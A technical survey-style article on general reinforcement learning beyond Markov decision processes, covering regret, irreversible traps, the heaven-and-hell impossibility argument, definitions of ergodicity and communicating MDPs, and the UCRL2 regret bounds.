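# Reinforcement learning beyond Markov decision processes: traps, ergodicity, recoverability and what can be guaranteed

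## Agents, histories and environments without states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment whose rules it does not know at the start. Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the agent can see the current state of the world and that this state holds everything in the past that matters for the future. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) points out that the general formulation allows an environment to depend on the full history, but that researchers develop and analyse most methods by assuming additional structure of this kind.

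General reinforcement learning does not assume that the environment is a Markov decision process. The environment's next response may depend on the entire history of interaction, and some mistakes may be permanent. The field's central results concern which guarantees of successful learning still hold and which assumptions restore the others.

### The interaction loop

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets up the problem in discrete time steps $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ At step $t$ the agent, or learner, chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set. The environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is the complete record of the exchange:

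$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1\, a_2 e_2 \cdots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns any history into probabilities for the next action, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that turns any history and current action into probabilities for the next percept, written $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. The true environment, the one the learner is in, is written $\mu$. Together, $\pi$ and $\nu$ determine the probability of every history, and $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ denotes the average over histories weighted by those probabilities.

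Restricting rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 loses little generality, since any bounded reward can be shifted and rescaled to fit without changing which policies are best. Finite sets of actions and percepts, together with the discounting described below, guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy.

The set-up includes very little else. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) use almost the same interface in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, and give the example of an agent that browses the Web through a terminal. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, and its observations are the pixels on the monitor. They also insist that experience be a single endless stream, with no episodes after which the environment resets. Many benchmarks do have such resets. An agent that loses an Atari game can play it again, as Leike remarks, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be unable to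 learn anything more.

### Discounted value, effective horizon and regret

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so theorists usually weight the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t \ge 0$, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \cdots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

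$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi[\,r_k \mid h_{<t}\,].$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step, so an agent that will always receive a reward of one half always has value one half. The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can reach from that history.

Discounting puts a practical limit on how far ahead the agent needs to look. The effective horizon at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of steps that hold all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

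$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The most common choice is geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed number $\gamma$ below 1. The ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is then $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the condition is $0.99^k \le 0.01$, so $k$ must be at least $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$, and the effective horizon is 459 steps. Rewards beyond this horizon can change the value of a policy by at most 0.01.

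The horizon is 459 steps however long the agent has lived. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, by contrast, the horizon at the same tolerance is about $99t$, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. This difference matters later because an agent with a growing horizon has more and more time to make up for a mistake.

Regret measures performance without any discounting. It is the expected reward that a policy loses over the first $m$ steps against the best policy for the true environment. Write $G_m(\pi,\mu)$ for the expected total of the first $m$ rewards when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. The regret is then

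$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} G_m(\pi',\mu) - G_m(\pi,\mu).$$

The maximum is over all policies $\pi'$, including those designed with full knowledge of $\mu$. Suppose the best policy earns 0.5 per step. A learner that earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then matches it has a regret that stays at 500. A learner that earns 0.4 on every step has a regret of $0.1m$, which grows without bound. Researchers commonly call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that $R_m/m$ goes to zero. The comparison policy $\pi'$ starts at step one with an empty history, whereas the optimal value $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ takes the learner's history so far as given. A learner whose early actions permanently reduced the reward it can earn may therefore have large regret while still getting the best value available to it.

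### Three classes of environment

An environment is an MDP if the last observation and the current action settle the probabilities of the next percept:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1}a_t).$$

Observations in an MDP are therefore called states. A simplified version of the service station that Dong and colleagues use is one example. The station holds one customer at a time, and the agent can see whether someone is there. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step; slow service is free and finishes at the next step with probability one half. If new customers arrive at a fixed rate, the environment has two states (customer, no customer) and two actions, and four rows of probabilities, one for each pair of state and action, describe it completely.

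In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, there is still an underlying state that moves according to fixed probabilities, but the agent sees only percepts that depend on it. Leike's illustration is a shopper in a supermarket, who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing on the shelves shows it. The full version of the service station has the same character. There the arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, since slow service damages the station's reputation. Whether someone is standing at the counter does not reveal that reputation. (If all waits beyond some length do equal harm, a finite number of hidden states is enough.)

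Dong and colleagues simulated this station to test agents that treat the visible state as complete. One baseline agent estimated the arrival rate and assumed it was fixed. Another occasionally tried fast service and measured the effect of this small change. Neither ever left the slow mode, presumably because occasional fast service among a dozen customers barely changes the longest wait. An agent built for general environments, which explored more persistently, eventually found that its own choices drive future arrivals, and its earnings rose towards the maximum of \$0.50 per step.

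A general environment is any rule $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Some of these rules have no underlying finite set of states, hidden or observed. One example is a box with two buttons, left and right, that gives a reward of 1 whenever pressing the right button makes the total number of right presses equal to the total number of left presses, and 0 otherwise. This is similar to, but simpler than, a task in *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023), where an agent on a grid of letters must visit A some number of times, then B, then C exactly as often as A.

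A theorem by Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, can be used to prove that no finite POMDP describes the box. They represent any environment as an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test. A test is a sequence of future actions and the percepts that might follow them. Each entry is the probability that, after that history, taking the test's actions produces its percepts. In a POMDP with $k$ hidden states, this probability depends on the history only through $k$ numbers, the probabilities of being in each state. Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same $k$ rows, so the table's rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most $k$.

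The histories "left pressed $n$ times" and the tests "press right $m$ times and be paid on the last press only", for $n$ and $m$ from 1 to $N$, form an $N \times N$ part of the table. The test succeeds with probability 1 if $m = n$ and 0 otherwise, so this part is the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite $k$ is enough.

*Reward Machines* (2020) likewise shows that finite-state machines cannot compute some rewards, such as those that depend on counting visits to a state. Bester and colleagues add a counter to the machine, so that the counter reading and the visible state together are again Markov. They then cap the length of every episode, which limits the counter and makes the number of states finite. A single endless run has no such cap. As Leike notes, the whole history can always be treated as the state, and in that sense every environment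 is a POMDP with infinitely many states. However, this only preserves the word "state", as the next step shows.

### What the Markov assumption supplies

In a finite MDP the learner returns to the same states many times, provided it can get back to them. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, it draws a fresh sample from the same distribution, so it can estimate the probability of each outcome by the fraction of visits on which that outcome occurred. After $n$ visits the standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.005 after 10,000 visits. There are finitely many state-action pairs, so a finite table can hold all the estimates.

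*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives an algorithm whose regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, in any MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$. The diameter is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The bound on regret per step therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. But the regret bound grows with $S$, and it is finite only if every state can be reached from every other.

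Put histories in the place of states and the argument collapses. The service station has two actions and four possible observations (arrival or not, departure or not), so there are up to $8^{10}$ histories of ten steps, more than a billion. Worse, the learner meets each of them at most once. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, puts it in four words: "no history ever repeats". One can still write a recursive equation for the optimal value, here with geometric discounting and the value normalised as above:

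$$V_\nu^*(h) = \max_a \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_\nu^*(hae)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$. In an MDP the corresponding equation relates a finite list of unknowns to one another. In the general case the history $hae$ on the right is always longer than $h$ on the left, so, as Hutter observes, no algorithm can learn by counting visits.

One response is to reduce histories to states that do repeat. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the practical literature as largely organised around this idea, with common tools including windows of recent observations, finite-state controllers and recurrent neural networks. Hutter showed that the reduced process need not be Markov, as long as the optimal values can be written approximately as a function of the reduced states.

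In the two-button box with $\gamma = 0.99$, any history in which one button is more than about 460 presses ahead has an optimal value below 0.01, because the next reward lies beyond the effective horizon. With those histories grouped together, fewer than a thousand states represent the optimal value everywhere to within 0.01, although no finite number reproduces the box exactly. But someone has to supply the right reduction, and a learner in an unknown environment does not have it.

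### Comparing whole hypotheses

The other response is to estimate the environment as a whole instead of piece by piece. The learner starts with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments, each a complete rule for every history, and checks which of them fit the record so far. Most theorems in the field assume that $\mathcal{M}$ is countable, so its members can be listed as $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$, and that the true environment $\mu$ is on the list. This assumption is weaker than it may sound, because there are only countably many computer programs, and so the class of all environments that a program can simulate is countable.

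The learner gives each candidate a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, with weights that sum to 1. Writing $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the percepts in $h$, given the actions in $h$, the Bayes mixture $\xi$ and the posterior weights are

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(h), \qquad w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}.$$

A countable class of environments allows every candidate a positive prior weight, whereas in a continuous family the true environment typically has weight zero. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that their proofs divide by prior weights and so would fail in the continuous case. When the true environment has positive weight, the mixture's predictions converge to those of that environment. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement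 Learning* (2024) treats this result as the foundation of the whole approach.

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It maximises expected discounted reward under a Bayes mixture over essentially all computable environments, with more prior weight on those that shorter programs can describe. No computer can run it exactly, and theorists study it as an idealised model of a learner with unlimited computing power.

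Evidence can accumulate this way even though no history recurs. Suppose a learner faces the two-button box with three equally weighted hypotheses: the counting rule, a rule that rewards every right press, and a rule that rewards each right press independently with probability $1/2$. It presses left and right in turn and receives a reward on each of its first ten right presses. That record has probability 1 under each of the first two hypotheses and $1/1024$ under the third, so the posterior weight of the third drops to $1/2049$.

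The two surviving hypotheses, however, remain equally probable however long the learner keeps alternating. They disagree only about right presses that leave the two totals unequal, and strict alternation never produces such a press. If every right press did earn a reward, the learner could double its reward by pressing only the right button, but it will not discover this by continuing to alternate. Leike proves in general that, whatever policy the learner follows, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability one, but the learner may remain wrong forever about the value of actions it never takes.

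In the box, one extra press on the right settles the matter and uses only a few steps. In other environments, the press that would settle it may lead into a trap, a situation from which the best reachable long-run reward is permanently lower than before, and the learner has no second run in which to use what it found out. Leike states the general reinforcement learning problem as finding a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a given class, and deliberately leaves open how to weigh success in one environment against failure in another. Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, asks for the largest class in which learning is possible at all, and reports that in some extreme cases learning is impossible. Both problems are versions of the question of when a single policy can do well in every environment of a class, in a single run, without advance knowledge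 of which environment it is in.

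## Traps and the argument that no guarantee is possible

Two simple environments show that no single policy can do well everywhere. In both, the learner goes left or right on the first step, and nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. In environment $\mu_1$, going left brings a reward of 1 on every step from then on, and going right brings a reward of 0. In environment $\mu_2$, the two actions are swapped. The two outcomes are usually called heaven and hell. Leike credits the example to a 2005 book by Hutter.

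### The regret calculation

A policy that knew the environment would collect a total reward of $m$ over $m$ steps in either case. A learner that always goes left has regret 0 in $\mu_1$ and regret $m$ in $\mu_2$, and a learner that always goes right has the reverse. Randomising does not help much. If the learner goes left with probability $p$, then

$$R_m(\pi,\mu_1) = (1-p)\,m, \qquad R_m(\pi,\mu_2) = p\,m.$$

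The two numbers add up to $m$ whatever $p$ is, so the larger is at least $m/2$. Choosing by a fair coin flip gives exactly $m/2$ in both environments, and no policy has a better worst case. This holds for every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power, because an algorithm affects its reward here only through $p$. Regret therefore grows linearly in at least one of the environments, and the class $\{\mu_1,\mu_2\}$ is not learnable.

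The same bound holds on average. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, suppose that each action is equally likely to be the good one, and note that every algorithm then has an expected regret of at least half the number of steps. This holds even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is good.

To test whether the problem arises only because the learner must gamble, we can add a safe action that keeps it at the start and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The learner can repeat this action for as long as it likes. The risky action leads to a reward of 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in the other. The safe action gives the same reward in both, so taking it doesn't help the learner tell them apart. The learner's behaviour therefore matters only through the number $K$ of safe steps it takes before the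 risky one, with $K = m$ if it never takes the risky action during the run.

If the risky action is good, each of the $K$ safe steps loses 0.5, so the regret is $K/2$. If it is bad, the best policy stays safe throughout and the regret is $(m-K)/2$. The two regrets add up to $m/2$ for every $K$, so the worst-case expected regret is at least $m/4$. An agent that never takes the risky action has regret $m/2$ when that action is good.

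*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) treats this loss from caution more generally. It considers policies that must be safe in two possible environments, and defines the smallest regret such a policy can have in one of them if it avoids an irreversible commitment with probability at least $q$. When this minimum regret is linear in $q$, avoiding the commitment with probability $q$ loses at least a fraction $q$ of the commitment's value. In the example, this lower bound is $qm/2$.

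### What counts as a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a precise test, for finite MDPs, of whether an action risks a trap. Let $V(s,\gamma)$ be the optimal value from state $s$ under geometric discounting, and let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the best value available if the learner first takes action $a$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the discount weight moves into the distant future, and temporary losses stop mattering. An action $a$ avoids traps in state $s$ if

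$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1} Q(s,a,\gamma) = \lim_{\gamma\to 1} V(s,\gamma),$$

and it risks a trap if the left side is smaller.

Suppose a robot that earns 1 per step takes a wrong turn, earns nothing for 50 steps and then carries on as before. The value it loses is $1-\gamma^{50}$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the wrong turn is not a trap. If the wrong turn instead damages a wheel and the robot earns 0.9 per step from then on, the loss stays at 0.1 however close $\gamma$ is to 1, and the regret grows like $0.1m$. A trap can therefore be mild, as long as it is permanent. Because the limit averages over chance outcomes, an action with a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to hell is also a trap if an equally rewarding action without that risk is available.

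### The five premises

The impossibility argument is short, but it needs all of the following:

1. The learner has a single run, with no resets.
2. Both environments belong to the class in which the learner has to succeed.
3. No evidence about which environment is the true one arrives before the irreversible step.
4. Nothing the learner does later can make up the loss.
5. Success means doing nearly as well as the best policy that knew the environment from the start.

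*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work by the assumption used to escape the heaven-or-hell problem. Each assumption denies one of the five premises. Plaut and colleagues group resets, connected environments and a more lenient definition of regret together as ways of assuming that every error is recoverable. These are better kept separate because they give the learner quite different guarantees.

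If the environment resets to its starting point every $H$ steps, the learner can try going left in the first episode and choose correctly in every later one, so its regret is at most $H$. Not all "episodic" results involve a real reset. Kosoy points out that some only compare the learner, in each episode, with the best policy from the state where the previous episodes left it. By this standard, a learner that enters hell in the first episode has no regret in any later one, even though it is still there.

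A designer who can shrink the class by ruling out $\mu_2$ can build a learner that goes left and has no regret. Some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review assumes that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, or that it starts with a policy known to be safe. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not such a strong assumption for tasks that people can already do, since somebody has the knowledge, and that the challenge is to transfer it to the algorithm. Enlarging the class never helps, because the bound of $m/2$ applies to every class that contains $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, including the class of all computable environments.

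**Earlier evidence.** Suppose the learner can wait at the start, earning nothing, and each step of waiting brings an independent clue that points to the right action with probability 0.8. The learner collects $n$ clues and follows the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of a wrong choice is at most $e^{-0.18n}$. With 77 clues, this is below one in a million, so the expected regret over a million steps is below 78. For a run of $m$ steps, the number of clues needed grows only like $\ln m$.

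This works only if the learner knows $m$ in advance. Because the clues are fallible, a learner that stops collecting them after 77 and then keeps acting indefinitely still has a tiny but fixed probability of being in hell. Its regret therefore eventually grows linearly again, though with a very small slope. A mentor, an adviser the learner can ask which action to take, is another source of evidence available before the mistake.

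Most regret bounds for MDPs assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. This assumption is of little use if it holds only under the optimal policy, which the learner does not know. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies allocation problems in which the decision-maker's choices influence the next state. It gives two instances in which the optimal policy keeps all states reachable from one another. A learner that does not know which instance it faces still has regret of at least a constant times $T-1$ in one of them, where $T$ is the length of the run.

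Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes comparing what the learner does at each step with what an informed agent would do after the same history. Going the wrong way then counts as one wrong decision instead of $m$ lost rewards. Hutter argues that one should not blame somebody too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in hell counts as successful by this standard, because all its actions there are equally good, and that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

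Both points are fair. Hutter's standard measures how well the learner uses the opportunities it still has. But someone deciding whether to deploy the learner will also want to know how many opportunities it is likely to destroy, and the original definition of regret is the relevant measure for that.

### Whether a good prior solves the problem

Prior knowledge about which environment is the true one can lower the expected regret, but does not make it sublinear. Suppose a learner has good reason to give $\mu_1$ a probability of 0.9 and $\mu_2$ a probability of 0.1. It should go left, which gives an expected regret of $0.1m$, compared with $0.5m$ in complete ignorance. No policy can do better with this information. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the expected regret falls to $0.001m$, which is still linear in $m$. To make it sublinear, the probability of the less likely environment would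 have to shrink as the run gets longer. And if $\mu_2$ is the true environment, going left gives a regret of $m$ whatever the prior was.

The prior also has to be chosen, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses heaven and hell to show how much depends on that choice. For any agent that acts optimally under its own prior, we can construct an environment in which the agent's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. We can then form a new prior that gives this environment a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the old mixture a weight of $\varepsilon$. Under the new prior, the agent has a value of at most $\varepsilon$, while any policy with a different first action has a value of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The new prior still gives positive weight to every environment that the old one allowed for, so the usual requirement that the true environment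 have positive weight does not rule out the new prior.

Regret also depends on whether the learner is uncertain about which environment it is in or the environment itself is random. In a single environment, a hidden coin toss before the first step could decide, with probability 0.9, that left leads to heaven. The learner would face the same odds as before, so it would again go left and earn $0.9m$ on average. But its regret would now be zero, because a learner that knew all the environment's rules would still not know how the coin fell. Replacing a class of environments with one average environment therefore removes the regret without adding any reward. A Bayesian agent can be optimal for the average environment, and this is often the best available goal, but it is a weaker guarantee than doing well in whichever environment is the real one.

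### Irreversibility and memory are separate difficulties

Environments can be unlearnable even when they don't depend on the whole past. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that heaven and hell are both deterministic MDPs. Three states and two actions describe each environment completely, and the learner can always see which state it is in.

The learner can identify its environment after one step, and if it is in hell, it will predict every later reward correctly. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced AIXI, describes the actions as "pure spectators" in the proof that the agent's predictions converge. The paper explains that simple bounds on reward do not follow, because actions matter for reward.

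The same difficulty arises even in the multi-armed bandit, a problem without states in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Algorithms with sublinear regret are well known for the standard problem. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou and Honda, 2022) adds the possibility of ruin, which ends the process early, and shows that no policy can then achieve sublinear regret. The paper instead aims for a policy that no other policy can outperform in one instance of the problem without earning less in another.

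Prediction is the reverse case, with long memory but no irreversibility. Suppose a learner has to predict the next bit of a sequence, receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and cannot influence the sequence. Each bit may depend on all the earlier ones in any way. The learner has a countable list of hypotheses, each of which determines the whole sequence, and the true one has prior weight $w$. At each step, the learner predicts the bit that is more probable under its Bayes mixture.

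The mixture gives the true sequence a probability of at least $w$, however long the sequence gets. On the other hand, each wrong prediction means that the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half. After $k$ mistakes the probability of the sequence so far is therefore at most $2^{-k}$. Hence $2^{-k} \ge w$, and

$$k \le \log_2(1/w).$$

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the predictor makes at most nine mistakes in total. For sequences with an element of chance, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* bounds the extra loss over $m$ predictions by a term of order $\sqrt{m}$, which is also sublinear.

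This is possible because the environment is passive, to use Hutter's term. A wrong prediction leaves the learner exactly where a right one would have, and the correct answer appears either way. An active learner can lack both of these advantages, and losing even the second alone can lead to many more mistakes. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of $N$ always gives a reward of 1 and all the others always give 0. The learner has to try them in some order, and for every order there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times. With about a million actions, it can fail about a million times, whereas a passive predictor with a million equally weighted hypotheses would make at most 19 mistakes. There is no trap here, since the right action always remains available and the regret never exceeds $N-1$. But with a million actions, a learner that has only a thousand steps will probably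 get no reward.

### Mistakes that take a long time to undo

Similarly, suppose hell has an exit, and a learner that goes the wrong way and then heads straight for the exit loses $D$ steps of reward before it reaches heaven. Its regret is at most $D$ however long it runs, so its average loss per step goes to zero and the two environments become learnable.

If $D$ is 100,000 and the run lasts ten million steps, a learner that makes the wrong first choice loses 1% of the total reward. If the run lasts 50,000 steps, the learner loses all of it, just as it would without an exit. For any run of at most $D$ steps, the original calculation still applies and the worst-case regret is at least $m/2$. Such a mistake is a quasi-trap. The learner can eventually undo it, but over shorter periods it works like a trap.

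Discounting has much the same effect as a short run. The value of being in hell, with the exit $D$ steps away, is $\gamma^D$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 0.37 for $D = 100$ and drops below 0.01 at $D = 459$, the effective horizon calculated earlier. Whether a more distant exit exists makes little difference to an agent that discounts at this rate.

To estimate how much value a nonfatal error can lose, Kosoy uses the maximum rate at which any state's optimal value changes with the discount factor, for discount factors between $\gamma$ and 1. Multiplying this rate by $1-\gamma$ gives an approximate upper limit on the loss. In hell with an exit, the optimal value is $\gamma^D$ and its derivative is $D\gamma^{D-1}$, which approaches $D$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the limit is $(1-\gamma)D$. For $\gamma = 0.999$ and $D = 100$ this is 0.1, close to the exact loss of $1-0.999^{100} \approx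 0.095$.

The diameter plays a similar role in the regret bound of Jaksch and colleagues, so a single state that takes very long to reach can make the bound useless for runs of realistic length, even if the rest of the environment is easy to move around. The learner may not even be able to tell whether hell has an exit. If every step on the way out looks the same and leaving takes longer than the run, the learner sees exactly the same history as it would if there were no exit.

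## What ergodicity means for chains, decision processes and rewards

Researchers usually rule out traps in an MDP by assuming that it is ergodic, but they use "ergodic" for several different properties. Some of these exclude traps, some require far more than the absence of traps, and one concerns the averaging of rewards and does not determine whether the MDP has traps.

### Ergodic chains

A stationary deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. Fixing such a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no actions to choose. A state of a finite chain is recurrent if the chain is certain to return after visiting it, and transient if the chain might never return. The recurrent states form one or more classes. Every state in a class can reach every other, and the chain never leaves a class once it enters.

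A chain is irreducible if all its states form a single recurrent class. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a chain ergodic if it is irreducible and aperiodic, which means that the numbers of steps in which it can return to a state have no common divisor larger than one. Ergodic theory does not require aperiodicity for a chain to be called ergodic, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

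### From every policy to some policy

Each policy in an MDP produces its own chain. Definitions of ergodicity for MDPs differ mainly in how many of these chains must be well connected.

Suppose a robot moves through a building in a loop, from the hall to the kitchen to the cellar and back to the hall. In each room it can drive fast, which always takes it to the next room, or slowly, which takes it there with probability one half and otherwise leaves it where it is. Under any policy, the robot keeps passing through all three rooms. This MDP is ergodic by the definition in Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs, because its states form a single recurrent class under every stationary deterministic policy. Some authors call such an MDP recurrent.

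*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires every stationary policy to produce an aperiodic chain, though this added requirement has no bearing on traps. The building doesn't meet it, because a robot that always drives fast returns to the hall exactly every third step. It would if fast driving failed once in a hundred tries.

If the robot can also wait in the cellar indefinitely, a policy that waits there makes the hall and the kitchen transient, so the MDP is no longer ergodic. It is still unichain, meaning that every policy produces a single recurrent class and possibly some transient states. If the robot can wait in the kitchen as well, the MDP is no longer unichain, because a policy that waits in both rooms has two recurrent classes. Where the robot ends up under that policy depends on where it starts.

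But it is still communicating, because for any two rooms some policy takes the robot from one to the other. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) notes the change from "every" policy to "some" policy, which makes the condition much weaker. The paper also shows how easily the unichain property breaks. If two separate unichain MDPs are connected by one action in each direction, a policy that never uses those actions has two recurrent classes. The combined MDP is therefore generally not unichain, even though the learner can always cross between the two parts.

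Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, use "ergodic" in a weaker sense than Puterman, requiring only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. In a finite MDP this is equivalent to being communicating. If such a policy exists, it eventually gets from any state $s$ to any other state $s'$, so there must be a route between them. Conversely, if there are routes between all states, a robot that chooses its actions at random will complete each route infinitely often with probability 1. Whether a theorem about "ergodic MDPs" applies to a building where the robot can wait in two rooms may therefore depend on which definition the theorem uses.

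If the cellar's exit leads to the kitchen instead of the hall, a robot that starts in the hall leaves it and never comes back, whatever it does. The MDP is then only weakly communicating, meaning that it consists of a closed set of states that can all reach one another, plus states that are transient under every policy. If the cellar has no exit, the robot can stay in the kitchen forever or go down to the cellar and stay there forever, so the MDP is not even weakly communicating.

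| Building | Ergodic (Puterman) | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop through all three rooms | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loop, with waiting in the cellar | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Loop, with waiting in the kitchen and cellar | no | no | yes | yes |
| Waiting in both; the cellar leads only to the kitchen | no | no | no | yes |
| Waiting in the kitchen; the cellar has no exit | no | no | no | no |

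In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so no action can lower it, and by Kosoy's test none risks a trap. Of the five buildings, only the one with the sealed cellar can contain a trap, and whether it does depends on the rewards. Going down to the cellar is a trap if the kitchen gives 0.9 per step and the cellar gives 0, but if the cellar gives 1 per step, the robot loses nothing by being stuck there.

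The term "multichain" has two senses. In the strict sense that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, an MDP is multichain if at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes. This includes the loop with waiting in two rooms, which has no traps. The looser sense is the one that matters for traps. It means a general MDP, with no guarantee that its states can reach one another.

Puterman's condition is far stronger than a learner needs. In an ergodic MDP no policy can avoid any state, so a learner explores all the states whatever policy it follows. Letting the robot stop somewhere is enough to violate the condition.

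### The diameter and what it guarantees

Jaksch and colleagues need only a communicating MDP. In symbols, the diameter in their regret bound is

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\,[\,T(s' \mid \pi, s)\,],$$

where $T(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when $D$ is finite. In full, their upper bound on the regret of their algorithm UCRL2, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

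$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

They calculate regret against $T$ times the best long-run average reward. This benchmark differs from the best expected total reward over $T$ steps by at most order $D$.

UCRL2 is an optimistic algorithm. It keeps confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability, picks the most rewarding MDP that fits within them, and follows the best policy for that MDP. Each phase ends when the learner has taken some action in some state as often during that phase as in all earlier phases together. It then updates the intervals and picks again. If the chosen MDP is roughly right, the learner earns close to the optimum. If it is wrong, the learner is probably trying something it knows little about, and the new data narrow the intervals.

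A finite diameter $D$ limits how much reward such an error can lose, because the best total reward for the remaining steps differs by at most $D$ between any two states. If the difference were larger, a learner in the worse state could move to the better one in at most $D$ steps on average, miss at most one unit of reward per step, and still collect more than the supposed best total for the worse state, which is impossible.

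The rest of the bound comes from adding up estimation errors. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and each further visit loses at most about $D$ times that error. Over $n$ visits, the terms $1/\sqrt{N}$ add up to roughly $2\sqrt{n}$. The sum over all $SA$ pairs is largest when the $T$ steps are spread evenly among them, which gives about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives the order $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

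The guarantee is weak for runs of ordinary length. No learner can lose more than $T$, so the bound is useless until it falls below $T$. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta = 0.01$, that takes about 13 billion steps. With a diameter of 200, it takes about 1.5 trillion. The constants in the proof are loose, and UCRL2 may do much better in practice, but the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of $D$.

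Some dependence on $D$ is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues also show that, for any algorithm and any $S, A \ge 10$, $D \ge 20\log_A S$ and $T \ge DSA$, there is an MDP of that size and diameter in which the expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

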